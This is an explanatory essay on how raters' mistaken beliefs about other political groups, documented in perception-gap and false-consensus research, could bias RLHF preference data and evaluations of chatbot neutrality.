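# How well people judge other groups' views, and what that means for AI raters

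## What raters are asked, and when they must guess what others think

Companies and researchers who build AI chatbots pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge the chatbots' answers. A rater reads one or more answers to a question and records, for example, which is better, whether one is offensive, or whether one leaves out the rater's side. Developers use these judgments to train and test models. Some judgments concern only the rater, but others depend on what the rater believes about other people, such as whether gun owners would find an answer insulting. Research on public opinion has found that such beliefs are often wrong. Whether these errors can reach an AI system depends first on what the rater was asked.

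### Ratings that train a model and ratings that test it

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. This makes it fluent, but it reproduces the ugly patterns in the text along with the good ones. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026) divides RLHF into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of the rater's role. Raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their judgments, perhaps by majority vote. They use the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any possible output. Then they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

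Developers use a reward model largely to save money, since it replaces most of the human judging. Raters compare answers because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people score single answers inconsistently. Their recorded choices, called preference data, are used to train the reward model, usually itself a language model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. When developers train the chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model, they also limit how far it can drift from the model it started as, a constraint described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the chatbot directly on the preference data without a reward model, so the raters' choices matter there just as much.

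Ratings can also be used to test a model without changing it, producing a score or a diagnosis. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 political issues, to see whether both sides of an issue could approve of the same answer. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each contested prompt and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. The team used these criteria to compare the behaviour of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had earlier compared public judgments of this kind with its own written principles for how its models should behave. Stray and colleagues point out that AI companies tune their models against evaluations of neutrality, so a test score can also end up changing how a model behaves.

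### Four questions about one answer

Suppose a user asks whether the government should tighten gun laws or protect broad gun rights, and a chatbot produces this:

> Supporters of stricter gun laws want background checks on every sale because they expect the checks to reduce shootings. Opponents see gun ownership as a constitutional right and doubt that criminals would obey new rules. Most Americans hold a view somewhere between the two.

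A rater, call her Ruth, favours stricter laws. A developer could ask her any of these:

- Do you prefer this answer to that other one?
- Does this answer represent your view?
- How would supporters of gun rights take it?
- Is it fair both to supporters of gun rights and to supporters of stricter laws?

When Ruth is asked which of two answers she prefers, she reads both and picks one. Her reasons may be good or bad, but she is reporting her own preference, so no fact about other people could show that she picked the wrong one.

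The same goes for whether the answer represents her view. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 people in the United States, "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", on a scale from 1 to 5. The wording matters. Stray and colleagues used the statement "This AI response includes my view", and Ruth could agree with that while giving the gun answer a middling score on the 1-to-5 scale, since only one of its three sentences is about her side. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in an automated version of the 1-to-5 test, an answer that takes a single stance often beats one that sets out several if the whole answer has to represent one user. With either wording, Ruth consults only her own view. A rater's judgment of how an output strikes her, or how well it represents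 her, is a first-person rating.

How supporters of gun rights would react to the answer is a different kind of question. Ruth might think they would be pleased that it mentions the constitution, or annoyed that it reduces their position to two arguments. She cannot settle this by rereading the answer, because she needs a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. Supporters of stricter laws are her in-group, and supporters of gun rights are an out-group, a group she does not belong to. Her prediction of how the out-group would rate the answer is called a vicarious rating.

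The term "vicarious" comes from work on offensive speech. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 2,310 YouTube comments on cable news videos, 600 of them chosen because they contained the word "gun". Democrats, Republicans and Independents each judged whether a comment offended them personally and whether it would offend people in the other two groups. Each comment therefore has three first-person views and six vicarious ones. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) generalised the idea by defining a group's vicarious annotation as a table with a row for each item and a column for each rater *outside* the group. Each cell holds that rater's answer to how a member would rate the item. If outsiders can predict a group well, a developer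 can recruit fewer of its members. The members' own ratings show whether the outsiders guessed right.

Second-order beliefs can also be about one's own group. If Ruth estimates what most other supporters of stricter laws think, that is a second-order belief, and it can be wrong too. In some rating tasks, raters estimate the views of people in general. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) describes a dataset whose raters read everyday moral rules and estimated how much of the world's population would agree with each, from "almost no one" to "universal".

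The fairness question is partly a judgment about the text. Ruth can count the sentences and see that each side has one. But the treatment is still unfair if the sentence about gun rights contains an argument that few supporters of gun rights care about, and she can't tell whether it does unless she knows what they care about. So she needs second-order beliefs about both groups.

It is less clear whether raters actually go to that trouble. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues also judged the statement "This AI response is fair", which names no group. Their agreement with it correlated strongly with their approval of the answer and with whether it included their view. They also gave a balanced answer about the same fairness score as an answer that argued only for their own side; on average the score fell by 2% or less. If they had been weighing fairness to both sides, the balanced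 answer would probably have scored clearly higher. Perhaps many of them took "fair" to mean "reasonable", or "fair to me". If so, a fairness question invites raters to answer from their own reaction unless it names the groups, in which case they have to guess what those groups think.

### When the instructions do not settle it

Many raters are never asked any of the four questions so clearly. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, whose raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could judge harmlessness by the company's policy, her own sense of the word, or what she takes the community's standard to be, and Coyne expects the resulting data to be an unsorted mix of all three. A team at Anthropic deliberately let its raters interpret the terms "as they see fit". Preference data can therefore contain vicarious judgments that nobody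 asked for.

Raters also rely on second-order beliefs when they guess what the developers want, but the developers can correct those guesses. The InstructGPT researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Nobody in that chat room could have told Ruth with the same authority what supporters of gun rights think.

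Coyne sees two ways raters can supply evidence of a community's views. If they are good at detecting what the community believes, it makes sense to ask them a question such as "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" If they are a representative sample of the community, each can simply give a first-person rating, and the combined ratings show the community's views. Sampling requires more recruiting, but raters don't have to judge correctly what other people think.

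### What it means to represent a group fairly

If Ruth does try to judge whether the gun answer is fair to supporters of gun rights, she still has to decide what "fair" means. People use the word in at least three ways. They may mean that an answer is correct about the group's views and the reasons for them, that it is correct about how many people hold those views, or that the group's members recognise themselves in it.

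The sample answer covers views and reasons tolerably well, though briefly, but it does badly on numbers. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked much the same question, they found six distinct viewpoints among their participants. About 61% wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% held a mixed position that accepted regulation while affirming gun rights. These shares are rough because only about 60 people answered each question, but they are hard to reconcile with a majority holding mixed views.

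Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, draw a related distinction between two aims for AI models. Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinion, aims to present the whole range of reasonable answers. Distributional pluralism aims to give each answer as often as the population does. A model with the first aim can present a widely held view beside a rare one and leave the reader thinking they are equally common. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each view has, which helps only if the model gets that right.

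The 1-to-5 question measures recognition. Poole-Dayan and colleagues sorted participants into viewpoints by how they voted on one another's written statements, and counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 on average. An answer's viewpoint coverage is the share of viewpoints it covers. In their worked example, an answer that reflects only the stricter-laws view and the mixed view covers two of six viewpoints, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it raises the score to about 0.66. Which figure to use depends on how much a small group should count.

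An answer can give a group's reasons correctly, and members of the group may still not recognize their own view in it. The sample's sentence about gun rights could have come from a campaign leaflet, and a woman who keeps a rifle for protection on a remote farm would not recognize her own view in it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues noticed that people who share a viewpoint do not all agree on whether an answer represents it. Poll figures alone would fail in a similar way, because they could be accurate without giving anyone's reasons.

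Conversely, people may well recognise their own views in an answer that improves on them. When Stray and colleagues sorted the written comments on default answers that participants had liked, about a quarter praised how the answer reflected the user's viewpoint, a category that included putting it more clearly than the user had. An answer could also reach full coverage by listing many views, including some that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in the answer that people actually support. An answer with all six gun-control viewpoints and two invented ones would have a coverage of 6/6 and a validity of 6/8.

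Apparent neutrality also differs from coverage of viewpoints, because a bland centrist answer can seem free of slant to raters while leaving most viewpoints out. Across seven models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that those with higher coverage tended to look *more* slanted to raters in a separate study (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, that could easily be chance, but the difference between the two measures doesn't depend on the correlation.

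Each of the three meanings needs different evidence. A careful outsider can check views and reasons against what the group has written, and a poll can show how many people hold each view, but only members can say whether they recognise themselves in the answer. A rater like Ruth, who has only the answer and a question about its fairness, has to rely on her own impression of the group for all three.

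### From a belief to a score

Suppose that many supporters of gun rights accept some kinds of background check, but a rater named Ruth believes they reject all of them. She compares two answers and marks the one that mentions this acceptance as less fair to them. If most of the raters share her belief, a majority vote will preserve the mistake. A reward model trained on these ratings then scores such answers lower, and the chatbot trained against it produces fewer of them. In an evaluation, the same ratings would lower the score of a model that described these supporters accurately.

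A rater's belief shapes a rating, which goes into a dataset used to train a reward model or compute an evaluation score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes preference data as noisy observations of an underlying measure of how good an answer is. Ruth's choice is one of these observations, and the belief behind it is not recorded unless someone also asked for her reasons.

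## How far people misjudge other groups' views

Ruth's mistake about gun owners and background checks was invented, but survey researchers have recorded many real ones. They ask members of a group whether they hold a view, ask outsiders to guess what share of the group holds it, and compare the two figures. The comparison can mislead because people are bad at turning impressions into percentages, whatever the subject, and because some may not answer sincerely. Both problems matter for AI raters. A rater who picks the better of two answers never gives a percentage, so an error that comes only from turning an impression into a percentage might not affect the rating.

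### Measuring the gap

The standard measure is the perception gap, which researchers give in percentage points:

> perception gap = share of the group thought to hold a view − share of the group that reports holding it

More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, surveyed Americans about the teaching of history in 2022. It found that 93% of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility to learn from the past and fix their mistakes. Democrats guessed 35%, a gap of −58 points, where the minus sign marks an underestimate. Similarly, 92% of Democrats wanted students to learn how the country's founding documents advanced freedom and equality, but Republicans guessed 45%, a gap of −47 points. Oshinski's *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* reports the same gaps without the minus sign.

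The 35% is the Democrats' estimate of the share of Republicans who would agree. Schwartz (2022), in *Americans Do Disagree on How History Should Be Taught*, an article about the same surveys of 5,500 adults, instead wrote that only 35% of Democrats thought Republicans would agree. That is a different quantity, since if every Democrat had guessed 35%, no Democrat would have thought that most Republicans agreed.

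The size of a gap also depends on the statement. Hardly anyone objects to learning from the past, for example. When 93% of a group agrees with a statement, a guess can be up to 93 points too low but at most 7 points too high. A pollster can therefore produce large gaps by choosing statements that almost everyone accepts.

### More in Common's surveys

*The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019), the organisation's first study of the subject, surveyed 2,100 American adults in the week after the November 2018 midterm elections. Democrats said whether they agreed with seven statements, and Republicans did the same with a different seven. Each group then estimated what percentage of the other party's voters believed each of that party's seven statements. Independents estimated both sets. The researchers reversed some statements so that a high figure always represented the position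 they considered more mainstream.

| Position | Share of the party holding it | Other party's estimate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Republicans, as Democrats saw them** | | | |
| Properly controlled immigration can be good | 85% | 52% | −33 |
| Racism still exists | 79% | 51% | −28 |
| Many Muslims are good Americans | 70% | 41% | −29 |
| Sexism still exists | 66% | 47% | −19 |
| Government should do more to keep guns from bad people | 65% | 47% | −18 |
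| Donald Trump is a flawed person | 48% | 47% | −1 |
| People are right to worry about climate change | 46% | 44% | −2 |
| **Democrats, as Republicans saw them** | | | |
| Most police are not bad people | 85% | 48% | −37 |
| Proud to be American, despite the country's flaws | 82% | 54% | −28 |
| Men need protection from false accusations of sexual assault | 74% | 45% | −29 |
| The borders should not be completely open | 71% | 38% | −33 |
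| Law-abiding citizens should have a right to firearms | 68% | 44% | −24 |
| America should not be a socialist country | 62% | 37% | −25 |
| The immigration agency ICE should not be abolished | 53% | 40% | −13 |

On average, Democrats underestimated Republicans by 19 points, and Republicans underestimated Democrats by 27. The two parties answered questions about different statements, so these averages don't show that Republicans are worse judges, and Yudkin and colleagues warn against the comparison.

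The study's best-known result is that each party thinks 55% of the other holds extreme views, when only about 30% does. The study counts any answer other than the mainstream one as extreme, which on climate change includes the answers of 54% of Republicans. The gaps in the table are a better guide because they do not depend on a definition of "extreme".

The most committed partisans made the largest errors. More in Common had earlier sorted Americans into seven types by their core beliefs. Progressive Activists, the type furthest to the left, thought that 33% of Republicans held the mainstream positions, when 66% did. Devoted Conservatives, the type furthest to the right, thought that 36% of Democrats did, when the figure was 71%. The most accurate type was the Politically Disengaged, who had the least education and knew the least about politics. Yudkin and colleagues conclude that difficulty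 with numbers doesn't fully explain the gaps, but this inference looks weaker once one works out how a person with no idea of the answers would have scored.

More in Common has since asked about other groups and other kinds of belief. People who are not Evangelical Christians guessed that 41% of Evangelicals would call their political party their most important identity. Only 4% did, an overestimate of 37 points. After the 2024 election, More in Common asked 5,005 people (Deseret News, 2024) what each party's supporters cared about most. Inflation was the top priority for both parties. But according to *The Priority Gap*, More in Common's report, every demographic group thought Democrats cared most about abortion, and on average they overestimated its importance to Democrats by 20 points. They also ranked policy on transgender people second among Democrats' concerns. Their guesses were closer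 to the priorities of Progressive Activists than to those of Democrats in general.

A rater who knows a group's position on every issue could still misjudge an answer by being wrong about which issues the group prioritizes. For example, a rater might know what Democrats think about abortion but mark down an answer on the Democratic platform because it opens with prices rather than abortion.

### The pattern across many studies

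More in Common chose its own statements, so its results are weak evidence that people misjudge other groups in general. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) draws on much broader evidence from 81 papers, mostly in economics. Researchers in these field studies asked people about others' opinions, characteristics or actions. The papers cover 434 separate beliefs, such as what share of other taxpayers evade tax, and contain 1,067,715 observations. Fifty-three of the papers had the data needed for the main analysis.

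Bursztyn and Yang counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. A standard deviation measures how widely a set of figures spreads, so this margin let them compare guesses about shares with guesses about incomes or scores. By that standard, only 20% of the beliefs were guessed correctly by more than half of the respondents, and over 30% were guessed wrongly by more than three-quarters.

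The errors also tended to fall on one side of the truth. For each belief, Bursztyn and Yang counted the people who guessed too high and the people who guessed too low, then divided the larger number by the smaller. The ratio was close to 1, meaning that the errors roughly balanced, in only about 10% of cases. It exceeded 1.5 in about 80% of cases and 2.5 in almost half. For the share of immigrants in the population, about three Europeans guessed too high for every one who guessed too low, and in the United States the ratio was above 11. This is the most worrying result for anyone who pools many people's judgments, because averaging largely cancels errors that scatter evenly around the truth but not errors that fall mostly on one side.

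People judge their own group more accurately than other groups. Democrats, for example, were 42% more likely than Republicans to judge correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. In eight of the papers, respondents answered the same question about their own group and another group, and five of these papers concerned Democrats and Republicans. On more than half of the questions, more respondents were right about their own group than about the other one. Their guesses about their own group also varied less from person to person and leaned less to one side.

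These figures may somewhat overstate misperception. Bursztyn and Yang did not require a paper to be about misperception, but they think researchers and journals probably favour studies that find it, so beliefs that people get right may have gone unpublished. That would inflate the number of errors more than their one-sidedness, since most of the papers do not mention one-sidedness.

A group's "true" opinions are also in doubt, because they are whatever its members told a pollster. If some of the Republicans who agreed that racism still exists were just giving the respectable answer, the Democrats' estimate was less wrong than it looks. Bursztyn and Yang acknowledge that when a view is stigmatized, people's answers about others may be closer to the truth than their answers about themselves. Some studies checked for this and found it was not a main concern, though it did matter in work on social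 distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Averages, spread and subject

Asking people what share of a group agrees with a statement gives one number per group, which can hide what kind of mistake they make. Nicholas Dias, Jacob Pearl and Yphtach Lelkes used a more detailed method, which the Annenberg School for Communication describes in *New Study Reveals Democrats and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity of Each Other's Views*. Each of more than 9,400 participants received 20 tokens representing 20 Democrats or 20 Republicans and placed them along a scale from 0 to 10. For participants asked about abortion, 0 meant that it should never be forbidden and 10 that it should never be permitted. Other participants did the same for gun control or immigration.

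Participants placed the average member of each party roughly correctly and did not significantly exaggerate how extreme that member was, which seems to contradict More in Common's findings. But they underestimated the diversity of views within the other party by more than a factor of two, and they also underestimated it within their own.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that of 20 Republicans, four stand at 3 on the abortion scale, four at 5, four at 8, four at 9 and four at 10. Their average is 7. A participant who puts ten tokens on 6 and ten on 8 gets the average right but places nobody at 5 or below, where eight of the 20 stand. On the question "What share of Republicans stand at 5 or below?", the perception gap is therefore −40 points. Some of More in Common's gaps may arise in this way, because people know roughly where the other party stands on average but underestimate how many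 of its members stand elsewhere.

The size of the error also varies with the subject. Parker, a researcher writing in *The Atlantic*, reports that people judge the other side's position fairly accurately on ordinary policy such as taxes and health care, but caricature it on culture-war issues. Conservatives in the study guessed that 63% of liberals would agree at least slightly with banning controversial speakers from campuses, while a third actually did. Liberals guessed that 57% of conservatives held hostile attitudes to immigrants, while 22% did. The participants came from online survey platforms and were not a representative sample, so the percentages are rough. But the sample would have to be off by 30 points or more to produce these gaps by itself.

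People tend to exaggerate how far apart the parties are, even on ordinary economic questions. In *We Think That They Think*, Kamdar, Ray and Ulate (2026) asked Americans what inflation they expected over the next year, and what they thought typical Democrats, Republicans and independents expected. People who support the president's party usually expect lower inflation, and respondents knew this. In 2023, under Joe Biden, they said Republicans expected more inflation than Democrats, and in 2025, under Donald Trump, they said the reverse. But they misjudged the size of the gap both times. In April 2025 it was about 3 percentage points, and respondents' average estimate was more than double that. Democrats and Republicans made similar errors.

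The two parties' guesses diverged only once, in the days before the 2024 election. Republicans thought Republicans expected less inflation than Democrats did, and Democrats thought the opposite. The disagreement vanished when Kamdar and colleagues told respondents to suppose that a particular candidate would win, so each side seems to have assumed that its own would. Raters can also misjudge a group's reaction because they are wrong about the circumstances the group is reacting to.

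### How uncertainty distorts percentages

In More in Common's table, the true shares range from 46% to 85%, but respondents' estimates all lie between 37% and 54%. Respondents hardly distinguished positions that about half the other party held from positions that a large majority held. The gaps between the estimates and the true shares are therefore smallest where the true share is near 50% (Trump's flaws, climate change, ICE) and mostly large where it is far from 50%.

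A person who knew nothing about either party and answered 50% every time would have underestimated Republicans by 16 points on average and Democrats by 21. The actual average underestimates were 19 and 27 points. So the good score of the Politically Disengaged does not show that they understand other people better, because they could have gotten it by answering "about half" to everything.

There is a well-developed theory of why people's estimates bunch together like this, which *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) calls uncertainty-based rescaling. When people are unsure of a proportion, they combine what they know about the case with a general expectation of how large proportions tend to be. This is often sensible. Someone who has met hardly any Cambodian Americans might think they make up well under 1% of the US population. But most groups people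 hear about are bigger than that, and the person's own acquaintances are a small sample, so it is reasonable to guess somewhat higher. The true figure is about 0.07%, so in this case the adjustment makes the guess worse.

The theory also assumes that people think of proportions as odds, the share that has a feature against the share that lacks it. A train that runs late 20% of the time has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives the logit:

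> logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A share of 50% has a logit of 0, shares above 50% have positive logits, and shares below have negative ones. The rescaling rule is then a weighted average:

> logit(reported) = g × logit(true) + (1 − g) × logit(prior)

The prior is the proportion a person would expect if they knew nothing about the case. The weight g is how much they rely on information about the case, from 0 (they report the prior) to 1 (they report the proportion as they know it).

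If a group makes up 5% of the population, g is 0.5 and the prior is 50%, the logit of the true figure is −2.94 and the logit of the prior is 0. The reported logit is then half of −2.94, or −1.47, which converts back to about 19%. A person with perfectly accurate information and no prejudice about the group would therefore report almost four times the true figure.

Landy and his colleagues tested the rule on two large surveys. In the first, by the polling firm Ipsos, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated what share of their country's population was, for example, Muslim, Christian, unemployed or over 65. In the second, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated the share born abroad. People overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones on 95 of the 98 Ipsos items, whatever the topic. The Ipsos estimates typically differed from the truth by 17 percentage points, and from the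 rule's predictions for a perfectly informed person by 6. In the European data, the corresponding differences were 9 and 5 points. Landy and his colleagues chose the weight and the prior to fit the data, which makes the rule look slightly more accurate than it is, but they had to fit every item with the same few numbers.

They found that most estimates of immigrant populations in the Ipsos survey were lower than the rule predicts for groups of that size, even though people in every country surveyed overestimated, sometimes eightfold. Commentators had blamed the overestimates on fear or the media, but if anything specific to immigration affected the estimates, it lowered them.

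*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. The rule did far better than explanations based on feelings about particular groups. People also made the same errors about groups with no political meaning, such as Americans who own a washing machine or hold a valid passport. Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* cites a YouGov poll in which Americans guessed that 30% of the country lives in New York City. The actual figure is about 3%, and prejudice seems unlikely to explain the error.

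Rescaling may not fully explain even how people misjudge the sizes of groups. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, replied to Guay and colleagues with experiments in which people looked at sets of Black and White faces. When 45% of the faces were Black, participants put the share at more than 50%. They also overestimated a 25% share of Black faces more than a 25% share of White faces. Rescaling towards a prior of 50% or less cannot lift an estimate above 50%, so Kardosh and Sklar accept that rescaling probably contributes but think that minority faces also stand out in perception and memory. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, had already disputed an earlier version of this claim, pointing out that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles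 among red ones.

Giving people reference points for percentages does not correct their misjudgments of group sizes. In the spring of 2025, YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the shares of adults who are transgender, own a gun, have a degree, have a pet or own a car. Half of them first read that 3% of adults is roughly the population of Washington State and that 20% is one in five. They gave lower estimates for every group than the other half did. Their estimates were more accurate for transgender people and gun owners but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, and their overall error was higher. The estimates may have been lower for every group because both reference percentages were small.

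### What rescaling cannot explain

These studies were mostly about group sizes. When applied to views, rescaling explains part of a perception gap but often leaves most of it unexplained. With a prior of 50%, rescaling moves an estimate towards 50% but never past it. A share of 93% can come out as 78%, or as 66% if people rely very little on what they know, but not as 35%. Averaging can't explain an estimate of 35% either, because the average of many guesses between 50% and 93% stays within that range. Careless answers can't explain it either, because random clicking would average about 50%.

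The table applies the rule, with a prior of 50%, to several of the estimates above.

| Share being estimated | True share | Rule with g = 0.5 | Rule with g = 0.25 | People's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans living in New York City | 3% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Evangelicals who put party first | 4% | 17% | 31% | 41% |
| Conservatives hostile to immigrants | 22% | 35% | 42% | 57% |
| Liberals for banning controversial speakers | 33% | 41% | 46% | 63% |
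| Democrats against completely open borders | 71% | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| Republicans who say racism still exists | 79% | 66% | 58% | 51% |
| Republicans for learning from the past | 93% | 78% | 66% | 35% |

The New York estimate is exactly what the rule gives when g is 0.25. The estimates about Evangelicals and about Republicans and racism would fit the rule if people had almost no information and fell back on 50%. The rule cannot produce the other four estimates, which are on the opposite side of 50% from the true figures. In More in Common's 2018 survey, a majority of the party being judged held 12 of the 14 positions, but the other party's estimate was below 50% for nine of those 12.

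With g at 0.5, rescaling turns 93% into 35% only if the prior is about 2%, rather than the assumed 50%. Democrats would then start out expecting almost no Republicans to agree with a statement about learning from the past. That expectation is itself a mistaken belief about Republicans, so changing the prior would not remove the misperception.

Rescaling also fails to explain why people exaggerate the difference between two groups. If respondents pulled their guesses about Democrats and Republicans towards the same prior, the guesses would be closer together than the groups' actual views, but on inflation they were further apart. Nor does rescaling easily explain why people underestimate the diversity of views within a group, since a person who was unsure where 20 Republicans stood would presumably spread the tokens out.

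Rescaling could partly explain why people judge their own group better, because they know less about outsiders and so have more reason to fall back on a general expectation. It could also explain one-sided errors, since it pulls everyone's estimate of a 93% share downwards. But then the errors should shrink and even out when the true share is near the middle of the scale. Bursztyn and Yang found no sign of this across the studies in their meta-analysis, though it mixes shares with incomes and other quantities, which may blur the pattern. In More in Common's data the errors do shrink near the middle, but nobody seems to have settled the question.

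A rater's estimate does the most harm when it falls on the wrong side of 50%. Ruth can recognise a fair description of gun-rights supporters if she knows that most of them accept some background checks, even if she doesn't know whether the share is 70% or 85%. She goes wrong when she thinks that most of them reject all background checks.

### Do people mean what they answer?

Survey researchers call an answer expressive when someone gives it to voice a feeling instead of a belief. A Democrat who is angry at Republicans might type "10%" while expecting the figure to be much higher. Such answers would make misperceptions look larger than they are. One way to detect them is to pay people for accuracy, so that anyone who answers expressively gives up money.

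In *How Accurate Are Beliefs About the Politics of Others?*, Carlson and Hill asked each participant in an experiment about four real respondents to the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. Participants estimated the probability that each respondent had voted for Donald Trump rather than Hillary Clinton in 2016, and revised their estimates as they learned details such as the respondent's race, state and party. A random selection of participants earned small payments for accurate answers.

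Participants overestimated support for Trump by only 2.3 points on average. Clinton voters' estimates leaned 3.5 points towards Clinton, and Trump voters' estimates leaned 8.6 points towards Trump. Estimates moved about 30 points closer to the truth when participants learned a person's party, and about 20 points closer when they learned which problem the person considered the country's most important. In the published paper, *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs* (2021), Carlson and Hill conclude that people are less biased than earlier work had suggested. A bias below 5 points is far smaller than More in Common's averages of 19 and 27.

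Payment explains little of the difference. Participants who could earn money were more accurate, but the improvement "was not dramatic". Bursztyn and Yang likewise found that studies that paid for accuracy did not report systematically fewer errors than other studies. Their evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide, because they compared different studies of different questions.

The more likely explanation is that Carlson and Hill set an easier task. The 2016 vote split almost evenly, so a person who answered 50% every time would have shown hardly any average bias. Election results are also public, whereas newspapers don't report how many Republicans think that many Muslims are good Americans. And participants judged voters from their own side and the other side together, so Clinton voters' errors and Trump voters' errors partly cancelled out. The participants' small bias shows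 that people can judge others well when the question is concrete and they have good clues, such as a person's party, but not that the gaps in attitudes about the other party aren't real.

Still, none of these studies paid partisans for accurate guesses about the statements with the largest gaps, so some of the 58-point gap on learning from the past may be venting. But payment changed little elsewhere, so venting probably doesn't account for most of the gap.

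### Evidence from outside the United States

Most research on parties' views of each other is American, but there is plenty of evidence from other countries on how well people know the make-up of their own society. The Ipsos and European surveys that Landy and colleagues reanalysed show the same errors across countries. For *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021) asked roughly 600 adults in Britain to make 25 estimates about the population. The respondents did reasonably well on car ownership, vegetarianism and voting, but seriously overestimated the numbers of gay people, Muslims and people born abroad. Rescaling would explain much of that, although vegetarians are also a small group and respondents estimated their number about right.

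There are also studies of opinion, but in most of them people judge the views of their own community. Bursztyn and Yang include surveys of young married men in Saudi Arabia about other men's support for women working outside the home, of married couples in India about a similar norm, and of students in Hong Kong about other students' attitudes to authoritarian rule. These studies show that researchers can measure second-order beliefs in very different societies, and in the Saudi case they checked that stigma was not the main reason for the gap between actual and perceived support. But they provide little evidence of how one side of a political divide sees the other.

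This leaves a gap in the evidence for anyone who collects ratings internationally, as Hitzig and colleagues did when they recruited people from 19 countries. A developer has good reason to expect that American Democrats and Republicans will misjudge each other on cultural questions, and to expect the errors to run in a particular direction. For supporters of rival parties in Brazil or Poland, the errors may be larger, smaller or about different things, so the developer would have to measure them.

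## Why people get other groups wrong

A developer who can't measure raters' errors in every country has to predict them, and those predictions depend on what causes the errors. Rescaling is one cause, but it does not explain the many estimates that fell on the wrong side of 50%. Researchers have proposed several other causes, which differ in the information people start from and do not all shift estimates in the same direction.

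### Judging others by oneself

People always know their own opinion, and their estimates of other people's opinions tend to lean toward it. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 320 Stanford undergraduates to imagine themselves in one of four situations with two possible responses. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each response, then said which they would choose themselves. In one situation, a supermarket had filmed a customer praising it and wanted permission to use the film in a commercial. Students who would give permission estimated that 76% of their peers would too, while students who would refuse estimated that 57% would give permission. Across the four situations, the two groups' estimates differed by an average of 17 percentage points.

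People may choose differently when the choice is real, so Ross and colleagues asked another 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The 48 who agreed estimated that 62% of students would do so, and the 32 who refused estimated 33%. The gap was widest when the board read "Repent". Half of the students asked to wear that board agreed, and they estimated 64%, while those who refused estimated 23%.

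People who hold a view give higher estimates of its popularity than people who do not, a gap psychologists call false consensus. They can still underestimate how popular their view is. Students read a story about a speeding ticket with mistakes on it, and 54% said they would contest the ticket in court. Those students thought only 48% would contest it, but their estimate was still higher than the 28% given by students who would have paid the fine.

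The size of the gap varies widely. In one study, 80 students classified themselves on 34 traits, habits and expectations and estimated how common each was among students. On 32 of the 34, as expected, students who put themselves in a category gave higher estimates for it than other students did. Supporters of women's liberation thought that 57% of students supported it, and other students thought 33% did. But students on the political left and other students gave nearly the same estimate of how many students were on the left (60% and 58%).

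### When projection is reasonable

Using one's own view to estimate other people's is called projection, and it need not be a mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this objection in 1989. Suppose Ruth has no idea how many people share one of her opinions, so that every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely to her. Her best estimate is 50%. Then she counts herself as one observation. She would be four times as likely to find a holder of the opinion in a population where 80% hold it as in one where 20% do, so she should now give the 80% possibility four times the weight of the 20% one. If she weights every possible share in this way and takes the average, she gets two-thirds. For someone who has observed n people, k of whom hold the opinion, the rule is:

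> best estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Ruth has observed one person who holds the opinion, so her estimate is 2/3. Someone who has observed only himself and does not hold it should estimate 1/3. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points even though neither has reasoned badly. Dawes (1999) complained that even some psychology professors accept that any one person is more likely to hold a common view, but don't see that finding a view in one person is evidence that it is common.

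By this standard, Ross's students projected too little, if anything. However, a gap of 33 points is justified only for people who know nothing about others. The justified gap is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of people whose choices a person knows, including their own, so it shrinks quickly as n grows. A gap of 17 points is about right for a student who knows her own choice and those of three other people. That seems reasonable for sandwich boards, since few students can have known what their friends would do. On political questions, most people have heard many opinions besides their own, so the justified gap is smaller.

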